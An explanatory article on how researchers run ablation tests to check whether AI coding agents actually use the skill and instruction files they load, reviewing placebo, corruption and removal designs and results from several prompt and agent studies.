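# Ablation tests of whether agents use the skill and instruction files they load

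## What does an ablation test of a skill file measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. The harness, the software around the model, carries out these actions and keeps the conversation going. Developers guide agents with written instructions. A *skill file*, usually named SKILL.md, describes how to do one kind of job, and the agent can load it when that job comes up. An *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing rules for a project, and the agent receives its text at the start of every session in that project.

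People also read these files, often to find out what an agent will do before they let it work on something of theirs. They assume that the text governs the agent's behavior. An experimenter can test this assumption with an ablation, which means removing or altering the text, holding everything else fixed, and looking for a change. Deciding which change to look for is difficult, because an agent can follow a file's rules without getting better results, or get better results from a file whose rules it ignores.

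### What the files contain

Here is an invented skill file for the repository of an online shop. (A migration is a small script that alters the structure of a database.)

```markdown
---
name: change-schema
description: Adds or changes database tables. Use when a task touches the schema.
---
1. Create the migration with `make migration`. Do not write it by hand.
2. Give every migration a reverse step.
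3. Before stopping, run the full test suite, not only the schema tests.
```

Column naming rules are in `references/naming.md`.
```

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced this format, which the company released as an open standard in December 2025. The Agent Skills *Specification* sets a fixed form only for the header, which must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The body can take any form, and the same folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

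An instruction file is looser still. The one for the same shop might read:

```markdown
# AGENTS.md
- Start the local server with `make serve`.
- Prices are integers, in cents.
- Never edit anything under `generated/`.
```

According to its website, AGENTS.md is a README for agents with no required fields, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it.

### How the text reaches the model

Skill files load in stages. At startup, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. If the task seems to match a description, the agent opens the file and its whole body enters the context, the text the model has before it as it works. Agent Skills recommends keeping that body under 5,000 tokens. Files bundled with the skill load only if the agent then opens them. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude receives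 a request about a PDF form, runs a command to read the PDF skill's body, opens a second file on filling out forms, and then starts the task.

Whether an agent loads a skill therefore depends heavily on one or two sentences of description, which *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls a routing signal. The agent may not see the full description, or any of it. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the company's coding agent Codex caps its opening list of skills at about 2% of the model's context window. With many skills installed, Codex first shortens the descriptions and may then leave some skills off the list, with a warning. A user can still call a skill by name, but otherwise the body loads only if the task matches the description.

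Instruction files skip the matching step. OpenAI's *Customization* describes AGENTS.md as guidance that applies before the agent starts work. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the harness inserts CLAUDE.md as a message after the system prompt (the standing instructions that open every conversation) and adds CLAUDE.md files from subdirectories when the agent works there.

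The text in an agent's context can differ from the file on disk. By default, Claude Code ignores a project's AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it, and it strips certain comments from CLAUDE.md before adding the rest to the model's context. A command lists the loaded files, and anyone running an ablation should use it, because removing a file that never loaded can't show whether the agent uses that file.

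Loading a file does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. The AGENTS.md site says an agent will run the test commands that a file lists, but Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and does not promise strict compliance. The two also differ on conflicts between files. According to the AGENTS.md site, the file nearest to the edited code takes precedence. Claude Code joins all the files it finds into one text, and Anthropic warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

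### Four things that "using a skill" can mean

A report that an agent used the change-schema skill could mean any of four things. The skill may have been *available*, with its description in the opening list. The agent may have *loaded* it, so that the three rules entered the context. The agent may have *acted on it*, for instance by running the full test suite because rule 3 calls for that. Or the skill may have *improved the outcome*, so that the new migration works and would have failed without the file.

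A session log shows whether the agent loaded the file, but it can't settle the last two claims, because both are about causes. An agent that runs the full suite with the file in context might also run it without the file, out of habits from training. A single run with the file doesn't show what the agent would have done without it.

Experimenters therefore have to choose where in this sequence to intervene. If they paste the body into the prompt, they skip the agent's decision to load it and measure what the text does once it is in context. If they only install the skill, they measure the whole sequence, but cannot tell an agent that never opens the file from one that opens it and ignores it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, ran their agents both ways. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, let the agent decide whether to load the skill.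 Pasting suits a skill writer who wants to compare two wordings, but only the installation design measures what a folder of installed skills does in daily work.

### Ways to change the text

Each condition of such an experiment is an *arm*. The table applies the common interventions to the change-schema file.

| Intervention | What the agent gets in that arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | No change-schema file | Does the file make any difference? |
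| Empty | The headings, with nothing under them | Does the frame have an effect without the content? |
| Placebo | A file of the same length and layout about resizing images | Would any text of this size do as well? |
| Paraphrase | The same three rules in other words | Does the exact wording matter? |
| Shuffle | The same rules in scrambled order | Does the order of the steps matter? |
| Corrupt | `make migration` altered to a wrong command | Does the agent follow the details, even false ones? |
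| Swap the name | The three rules under the name "resize-images" | Does the effect survive a wrong label? |
| Swap the body | Image-resizing steps under the name "change-schema" | Does the label have an effect without its procedure? |

Removal is the least specific of these tests because it takes away not only the rules but also the headings, several hundred tokens of text and the hint that a relevant procedure exists. If the agent then does worse, any of these losses could be the reason. The other arms help separate them. A difference in performance between the real file and a placebo suggests that the content matters, rather than the length. But a placebo can itself distract the agent and make it do worse, so the test also needs an arm with no file. The two swaps are interpreted together. If the effect stays with the body when its name changes, the procedure causes it.

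The no-file condition also varies between studies. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) delete the skill entirely in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*. Wang and colleagues withhold only the body and keep the name and description, so their comparison leaves out the description's own effect, which may be quite large if the description names the right tool.

Tests with the same label can also differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues use a complete and sensible procedure from another field as their placebo. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, use unrelated text in one arm and strings of meaningless characters in another. They also distinguish emptying the text from removing it, and their empty arm keeps a line introducing an insight from past work, with nothing after it. The tests covered both trajectories (stored logs of an agent's earlier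 observations and actions) and distilled lessons (short rules drawn from such logs). Zhao and colleagues shuffled only the trajectories and corrupted only the lessons, so the results for the two kinds of text can't all be compared arm by arm.

### Outcome, adherence and reliance

Once the arms have run, there are three things to measure.

*Outcome* is whether the agent solved the task, as determined by a test or checker. *Adherence* is whether the agent followed the text's instructions, whatever the outcome. *Reliance* is how much an answer or action changes when the text is changed or removed.

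In one invented task for the shop, an agent adds a "last login" column to the customer table. It writes the migration by hand and includes a reverse step both with and without the skill file. Without the file, it then runs the schema tests and stops, while with the file it runs the full test suite, which takes another eleven minutes and finds no problems. The checker passes both runs.

The file made no difference to the outcome. The agent adhered to rules 2 and 3 but broke rule 1. It relied on the file for only one of the two rules it followed, since it ran the full suite only when the file told it to but wrote the reverse step in both arms. Someone who had read the file and watched only the run that used it would credit the file with both habits and be wrong about the reverse step. If the final migration is the same in both arms, reliance is zero for the answer and above zero for the actions,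 so a reliance figure means little unless the reader knows which of these the experimenter compared.

An agent can also rely on the file's text, and get a better outcome because of it, without adhering to the file's rules. For example, an agent might fail a harder task without the file. With the file in context, it follows none of the three rules, but the mention of `make migration` leads it to the project's build file, where it finds a database setting it had been missing and solves the task.

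Hu and colleagues express reliance and benefit as two formulas. In these formulas, *d*(file) is the agent's final answer with the skill, *d*(none) is its final answer to the same problem without it, and *d*\* is the correct answer. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

- reliance = [*d*(file) ≠ *d*(none)]
- signed utility = [*d*(file) = *d*\*] − [*d*(none) = *d*\*]

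Signed utility is +1 when the skill rescues an answer, −1 when it spoils one, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many problems it gives the change in the solve rate, and it can conceal a lot. If a file rescues ten answers out of a hundred and spoils ten others, the solve rate stays flat while reliance is at least 20%. (It may be higher, since trading one wrong answer for another counts as reliance too.)

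Adherence is harder to score, because someone has to turn a written instruction into a check. Wang and colleagues pick rules that name a command, path or identifier, and write requests that call for the rule without mentioning it. They measure adherence by checking whether a single answer contains the required string and whether a working agent takes the required action, and they measure outcome by checking whether the finished product is correct. They note that an answer can also pass the string check by merely repeating something in the file.

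Token use and running time should be reported alongside all of these measures, because a pass rate doesn't reflect the eleven wasted minutes in the example. Dong and colleagues call such a case an efficiency regression when both runs pass, the audited run takes more tokens and more time than the comparison run, and either tokens or time more than doubles.

### Why every arm gets the same tasks

Tasks usually differ in difficulty by far more than a skill file could make up for. If the no-file arm worked on fifty tasks and the real-file arm on fifty others, a gap between them might only reflect an easier batch. So experimenters give every arm the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Dong and colleagues also fix the model, harness, checker, input data and starting state of the repository, so the skill is the only planned difference between arms.

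Suppose an agent attempts the same 50 tasks with and without the skill file. It succeeds both times on 30 tasks, fails both times on 12, succeeds only with the file on 6, and succeeds only without it on 2. That makes 36 successes with the file and 32 without. The difference comes entirely from the eight tasks with different outcomes, few enough for a researcher to read each log and see what the agent did differently. Using the same tasks matters even more for measuring reliance, because a researcher can't tell whether the answer changed unless both answers are to the same problem.

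Pairing doesn't remove chance, because the same agent can get different results on the same task with the same file. A change between arms therefore counts only insofar as it exceeds the change between repeated runs of one arm. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example from her own evaluation tool. One configuration of an agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, and a single task, with an advantage of 0.300, accounted for the lead. When she ran each configuration three more times and reduced the repeats to one score per task, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two configurations scored the same on the task that had produced the original lead.

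## What did earlier studies find about irrelevant and misleading prompts?

Researchers tested models with placebo and corrupted prompts several years before skill files existed. The tasks were simple, mostly classifying short texts, and models often did about as well with these prompts as with proper ones. Later studies found cases where the same kinds of prompts made performance much worse. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model could get the same information elsewhere, and that question also applies to skill files.

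### Irrelevant instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, worked on natural language inference. In this task a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it. "Anna owned a car" follows from "Anna sold her car on Tuesday", for example. A template turns each such pair into a prompt. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates, including these:

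| Kind | Template |
|---|---|
| Instructive | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Irrelevant | {premise} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{hypothesis}"? |
| Misleading | {premise} Is this grammatically correct? {hypothesis} |

They also wrote milder misleading templates, which ask about a related task such as paraphrasing, and null templates, which join the two sentences with no added words. For every template, the correct answer was "yes" if the hypothesis followed from the premise and "no" if it didn't. A person who understood the instructions should therefore do best with the instructive templates.

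In the main experiments, the researchers put between 4 and 256 solved pairs into one template, trained a model on them by updating its weights, and tested it on new pairs in the same template. They used the same four draws of training pairs for every template, so a more helpful template would show up as faster learning.

One of the models tested was T0, which its developers had already trained on many tasks phrased as written instructions, a process called instruction tuning. After 32 examples, the version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had a median accuracy of 75.5% with instructive templates and 76.0% with irrelevant ones. Its median accuracy was 72.6% with extremely misleading templates and 69.7% with null templates.

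Webson and Pavlick report no practical difference between instructive and irrelevant templates for any model that learned from examples, up to GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Their evidence on GPT-3 is weaker, though. They put 16 examples in its prompt instead of training it, and its median was 65.3% with instructive templates and 61.0% with irrelevant ones. Cost and usage limits kept them from repeating the runs with other sets of examples, so the four-point gap could be real.

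The models did respond to the templates, since they did worse with the null ones than with the rest. Some of the features they responded to were superficial. Removing the quotation marks and question marks from the irrelevant templates substantially lowered accuracy for T0 and for ALBERT, a much smaller model. The answer words mattered even more. ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower when "no" meant "it follows" and "yes" meant "it doesn't" than when the words had their normal meanings.

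Webson and Pavlick also ran the models with no examples. Most scored barely above chance, but the instruction-tuned models did better. The table shows averages of the accuracies that Webson and Pavlick list for individual templates. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets. A model that always answered "yes" would score 52.7%.

| Model, no examples | Instructive | Mildly misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
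|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (3 billion parameters) | 65.7% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 60.5% |
| T0 (11 billion) | 75.7% | 71.0% | 61.4% | 63.1% |
| T0++ (11 billion) | 82.4% | 73.1% | 63.5% | 57.7% |

The wording mattered little for the smallest model and a great deal for T0++, the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind. Webson and Pavlick put more weight on exceptions to this pattern. T0++ scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, about the same as with the instructive template "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

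This case is striking partly because the comparison uses "Are we justified in saying", the weakest of the ten instructive templates for T0++. The best reached 87%. With the template "Is this French?", by contrast, T0++ scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% it would get by answering "no" every time. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model was answering the question in the template or was confused by it and guessed.

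Training examples nearly eliminated the effect of prompt wording on T0++. Without any examples, its average accuracy was almost 25 points higher with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. After training on 16 examples, it averaged 83.2% with instructive templates and 82.1% with irrelevant ones. The model could learn the task from the examples, so it no longer needed the instructions. The study's best-known result, that irrelevant instructions work as well as real ones, comes from tests in which the model had such examples.

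### Wrong labels in the examples

Other researchers tested whether the examples in a prompt have to be correct. In *in-context learning*, a developer puts solved examples into the prompt without changing the model's weights. A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain 16 reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by the review to classify. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) kept the texts of such examples but replaced their labels with randomly chosen ones.

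The study tested six language models on 26 datasets, scoring each model's answers in two ways. Nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even examples with only wrong labels were better than none. GPT-J kept 97% of the gain from correct examples on multiple-choice questions, but lost nearly ten points on classification tasks.

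To find out where the gain came from, Min and colleagues altered other parts of the examples:

- Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source cost 3 to 16 points in every set-up but one.
- Replacing the labels with random English words, so that the prompt no longer revealed the possible answers, cost 5 to 16 points when the model rated each label given the text. It cost at most 2 points when the model rated the text given each label.
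- Leaving out the labels, or leaving out the texts, brought the models down to about the level they reached with no examples, or below it.

They thought the examples mainly tell the model which task it is facing and what an answer looks like, while the ability to do the task comes from earlier training. They expected written instructions to work the same way. They also noted that in-context learning may fail on a task whose rule the model hasn't already learned, a limit that matters for skill files.

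A reply came within months. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that averaging over datasets had hidden large effects. They varied the share of correct labels, *s*, and fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy, *y*:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*s*

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive the model is to wrong labels. For 17 classification datasets taken together, it was as high as 0.309, meaning that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels. At that rate, random labels would lower accuracy by about 15 points on a task with two answers, because half of the labels would still be right by chance. For individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset.

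Part of the disagreement comes from method. For many of their results, Min and colleagues scored answers by having the model rate the text given each label, which makes models less sensitive to wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues also found that if most of the texts in a dataset belong to one category, randomizing the labels changes how often each label appears, which alone can hurt performance. When they reran the imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label, the average slope was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another.

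Slopes below 0.1 occurred on tasks where the model scored barely above chance even with correct labels. Bad examples can't lower such a score much, so a flat result there is weak evidence that the model ignores them. A more detailed task description also lowered the slope by making up for bad examples. This fits the T0++ results, in which examples made up for a missing description.

Yoo and colleagues also proposed a ratio that would suit tests of skill files:

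ratio = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no examples)

If a model scores 70% with correct labels, 66% with random ones and 50% with no examples, the ratio is (70 − 66)/(70 − 50), or 0.2, so only a fifth of the benefit depends on the labels being right. For a skill file, the three scores would come from the real file, a placebo and no file. The ratio becomes unstable when the real file barely helps, because the denominator is close to zero.

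Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that they contradicted what the words normally mean. They tested several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models kept answering according to the ordinary meanings, while large ones could follow the examples instead. The researchers also used labels unrelated to the texts, such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model had to learn the rule from the examples. This ability also appeared mainly in large models. Instruction tuning improved it, but strengthened the models' use of prior knowledge even more.

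*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern in the LLaMa and Falcon models. Where a model had done better than guessing with the normal labels, reversing them usually made its performance significantly worse. By 2023, the claim that labels hardly matter had narrowed to models and tasks where prior knowledge could make up for wrong labels.

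### Training without the instructions

Instruction tuning is supposed to teach models to use written instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by removing the instructions from the training. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version of the experiment, every task came with its full written definition. In another, classification tasks came with only a list of the allowed answers, and the remaining tasks had no definition. The prompts in both versions included two solved examples per task. The two models did almost equally well on the new tasks.

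The researchers then compared the trained model with a program that picked one of the allowed answers at random. The program got 42.6% of the classification questions right. Before instruction tuning, the model got 12.8% right, largely because only 27% of its outputs were allowed answers. After training on one item per task, 97% of its outputs were allowed answers and it got 43% right. This early gain may have come mostly from learning the answer format. With 200 items per task, the score rose to 52%, so the model did learn more than the format.

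Kung and Peng also trained models on wrongly solved examples. With up to 50 items per task, these models did almost as well as models trained on correct examples. But when the wrong examples appeared in the prompt at test time, scores fell, mostly on tasks that ask the model to complete an analogy. In those tasks, the examples define the relation the model has to continue, so a wrong example gives it the wrong relation.

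Alpaca, a model trained on a wide variety of instructions, was another exception. Removing the definitions at test time hurt it more when it had to write an answer than when it could choose one. Its score fell 3.4 points on classification tasks, where the prompt still listed the possible answers. On tasks that require free text, the prompt had only one solved example left, and Alpaca lost 9.6 points on a measure of overlap with a reference answer.

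### Placebo thoughts for an agent

Researchers later made similar changes to models' written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the final answer changed.

The earlier study closest to the skill-file tests is *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024). ReAct prompts agents with worked examples that mix actions and "thoughts". The study tested this in AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. The prompt contains two solved jobs, with thoughts such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." between actions like opening a cabinet. The agent is meant to write similar thoughts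 as it plays.

Verma and colleagues kept the actions in the examples but replaced the thoughts with advice that contained no information about the task, such as taking a deep breath and working step by step. If the useful information was in the thoughts, the agent should have failed more often.

The peer-reviewed version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, includes an arm with no thoughts. These are its success rates in AlfWorld:

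| Model | No thoughts | Real thoughts | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 30% |

The researchers concluded that the content of the thoughts has little influence on performance. The GPT-3.5-Turbo results fit that conclusion, but the GPT-4 results don't add support for it. GPT-4 performed comparably with real and placebo thoughts because it did badly with both, and it succeeded far more often with no thoughts.

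Claude Opus is a clear exception. It solved about 34 of 60 jobs with real thoughts and 18 with placebos, and it did better with no thoughts than with placebos, so the real thoughts helped and the placebos probably did harm. GPT-3.5-Instruct leans the same way, but its figures changed between versions. Its success rate with real thoughts was 44.7% in the 2024 version and 50.7% in the later one, while its placebo rate was 41% in both, so the gap grew from under 4 points to almost 10.

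Changing the solved jobs themselves had much larger effects. When both examples came from a different type of job, success fell to between 0% and 6.6% for all four models in the 2024 version, although the types share most of their actions. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6% but slightly raised GPT-3.5-Instruct's. These agents depended heavily on the text in their prompts, but they often didn't need commentary on steps that the example then demonstrated.

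Bhambri and colleagues repeated the tests in WebShop, a simulated online store, and again found little difference between prompts. But no model succeeded on more than 8% of the tasks with any prompt. As with the hardest datasets of Yoo and colleagues, success rates were so low that a worse prompt could hardly reduce them.

### What carries over to skill files

The early null results come mostly from tasks with a short list of possible answers. With two answers to choose from, a model can be right half the time without reading the instructions. An agent can't rely on guessing when it has to run a particular command, such as `make migration` to create migrations in the earlier online shop example, because it needs to find out that the command exists.

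It may find out without the skill file, however. An agent can search the repository, read the build file, look at earlier migrations and learn from error messages. These sources do for an agent roughly what the training examples did for T0++. So the question to ask about each line of a skill file is what else would have told the agent the same thing, and the three rules in the shop's file would probably get different answers:

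- Many models would write a reverse step for a migration out of habit, so removing that rule may change nothing.
- The command `make migration` is in the build file. Removing the rule matters if the agent doesn't look there, and it may cost only a few extra steps if the agent does.
- The rule to run the full test suite expresses a preference of the shop's developers. Unless the repository records it elsewhere, an agent without the skill file has no way of knowing it.

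The last kind of rule resembles the "foo" and "bar" labels of Wei and colleagues, where the prompt is the only source of the answer. The earlier studies give reason to expect a placebo to do well compared with a file of general advice, but no reason to expect it to replace a rule of this kind. Experimenters compared real and irrelevant skill files directly in 2026.

These studies also measured outcomes and seldom measured adherence to the prompt, which limits how far their findings apply to agents. For most misleading templates, a model that followed the template would have scored badly, so a high score suggests that the model disregarded the question it was asked. But an irrelevant sentence about zoning contains no instruction to obey or disobey. Tests of agents can score adherence separately, and there are some written rules that agents almost always follow.

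Finally, the models in these experiments are much weaker than those that now run coding agents. Larger models were better at following examples that contradicted their prior knowledge, which suggests that a current agent could follow an unusual procedure if the file describes it explicitly. But stronger models also know more and can find out more for themselves, so more of a typical skill file will be redundant. Newer models could therefore follow a file more closely and still gain less from it.

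## What changes when the file is removed?

The simplest ablation is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a file. In comparisons from 2026, agents often failed many more tasks without a skill file written for that kind of task. Without a project's instruction file, they solved about as many tasks as with it, but they worked differently and usually at lower cost.

### Skill files written for the task

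*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Agents attempt each task with and without a folder of skills written by people, and when they have the folder, they decide whether to open the skills. A test script determines whether they passed. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

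Li and colleagues found that skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The combinations share their tasks, so their results aren't independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gain.

An agent that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so the study also reports a normalized gain, *g*, the share of the remaining failures that skills eliminate:

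*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

For example, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so its normalized gain *g* is 0.197/0.532, or 37%. MiniMax M3 gained more points (23.3 against 19.7) but started from 29.7%, so its *g* was lower, at 33%.

The same files helped the same model more in some harnesses than in others. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in their own developers' harnesses than in OpenHands. Gains also varied by field, averaging 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because models learn less about specialized scientific procedures in training.

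These gains probably overstate how much a skill helps on an average task. The researchers rejected submissions whose skills gave away the answer, but they also rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the arms, and this second filter favors tasks where skills matter.

On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skill files and then attempt the task with only those. The agents scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-written skills had raised scores on the same combinations by at least 18 points. Judging by the logs, the quality of the text seems to have been only part of the reason. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some spent effort on writing the files that they needed for the task, and some followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong.

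SkillsBench's results differ between versions, so it matters which one is cited. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an earlier version with 86 tasks and seven combinations, in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points. In that version, skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39.3 points in the worst case, whereas in the current version they lower it on 13 of 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task now has 54 runs per arm, so 7.4 points is a loss of four passes, which could easily be chance. The logs show some plausible causes of harm, though, such as a skill that prescribes a much heavier procedure than the task needs.

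### Skills the agent has to find

In daily use, nobody places the right skills next to each task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested what happens as agents lose this advantage. Their example is a SkillsBench task in which the agent must count flooding days at river gauges. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. Liu and colleagues consider this almost a complete solution. These skills would also work for other gauges and dates, so they can satisfy Li and colleagues' rule against task-specific answers and still contain nearly everything this task requires.

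The study tested three models, each in a different harness, on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task in every arm. The researchers also collected about 34,000 skills from public repositories for the agents to search. The table shows pass rates.

| What the agent has | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
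| The task's own skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five skills it finds in a collection that includes the task's own | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five skills it finds in the collection without the task's own | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's advantage over runs without skills shrinks from 20 points to 3. Part of the loss occurs before the agent reads any procedure. When Claude was free to choose, it loaded all of the task's own skills in only 49% of runs. When the researchers added unrelated skills to the folder, that share fell to 31% and the pass rate fell to 43.5%. But loading isn't enough, since ordering Kimi to load everything didn't improve its pass rate. When free to choose, Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude.

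With only general skills to choose from, Kimi and Qwen score slightly below their no-skill results, and Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. The evidence for this is thin, because each arm has 252 runs, so Kimi's deficit of 2.0 points amounts to five runs and Qwen's 0.8 points to about two. If the runs were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be roughly four points. Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points is also smaller than that, and Claude opened a skill in only 16% of its runs in this arm. None of the three models did clearly better or worse than it did without skills.

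### Instruction files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested instruction files on real programming issues in Python projects. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark whose projects have no instruction files, and built a new benchmark, CtxBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that do. The three arms were no file, a file written by a language model and, on CtxBench only, the file that the project's developers had written. Four agents attempted each task once per arm. These are the CtxBench results:

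| Model | Solved, no file | Solved, model's file | Solved, developers' file | Steps, no file | Steps, model's file | Steps, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 40.7 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 40.6 | 46.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 31.5 | 34.2 | 32.8 |

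Each solve rate has a standard error of about four points. Averaged over the agents, the developers' files raised the solve rate by 2.4 points (*p* = 0.21) and the model-written files lowered it by about 2 (*p* = 0.37). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect, so neither result is good evidence of a change. On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files lowered the average by half a point (*p* = 0.87). On CtxBench, the solve rate was higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones (*p* = 0.038).

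Every agent took more steps with either model-written or developer-written files. Model-written files increased the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and developers' files increased it by nearly 20%. These increases were statistically significant. With a file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the project's own tools more. GPT-5.2 also produced 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files than without them.

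The agents seem to have followed many of the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may arise because files are more likely to mention uv in projects that rely on it. But the agents also used such tools more with the files than without them on the same tasks. In the terms of the first section, the agents relied on the files in their actions, but the outcome didn't detectably change.

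Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one section at a time from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the section on testing, the average cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on CtxBench and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite, while the solve rate didn't change significantly on either benchmark. The section apparently made the agent do extra work that didn't make its solutions more likely to pass the final check.

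Instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps each agent took before first touching a file that the real fix had changed. Another common section of these files is a repository overview, which should help agents find the right code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

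Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that model-written files don't help agents solve tasks, even though the agents follow them, because the files mostly repeat information already in the repository. To check, they deleted all other documentation and example code and reran three of the agents on CtxBench. The model-written files then raised performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A gain that small could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if the agents normally got the same information elsewhere. The same explanation fits the larger gains on SkillsBench, where many skills contain procedures that the agent can't look up in the task's own files.

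Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests a different reason. His study controls more tightly how the text reaches the agent. Normally an agent can receive an instruction file twice, once when the harness loads it and again if the agent opens it, as GPT-5.1 mini did. Khatri deleted AGENTS.md from the working folder in every arm. One arm got nothing in its place, one got the full text in its prompt, and one got a folder of reference pages with a hint to consult them. He ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17. The tasks came from three Python projects, and each was run three times per arm, for 288 scored runs.

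| Agent | No text | Full text in the prompt | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences are no larger than expected from chance. Khatri's equivalence test, which bounds how large an effect could be, puts them below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. But the study is small, and most tasks were so easy or so hard that an agent passed or failed every time, regardless of the text it was given. In his simulation, a design with 17 tasks detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. The last column is also hard to interpret because the reference pages in two of the three projects had 10 to 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md.

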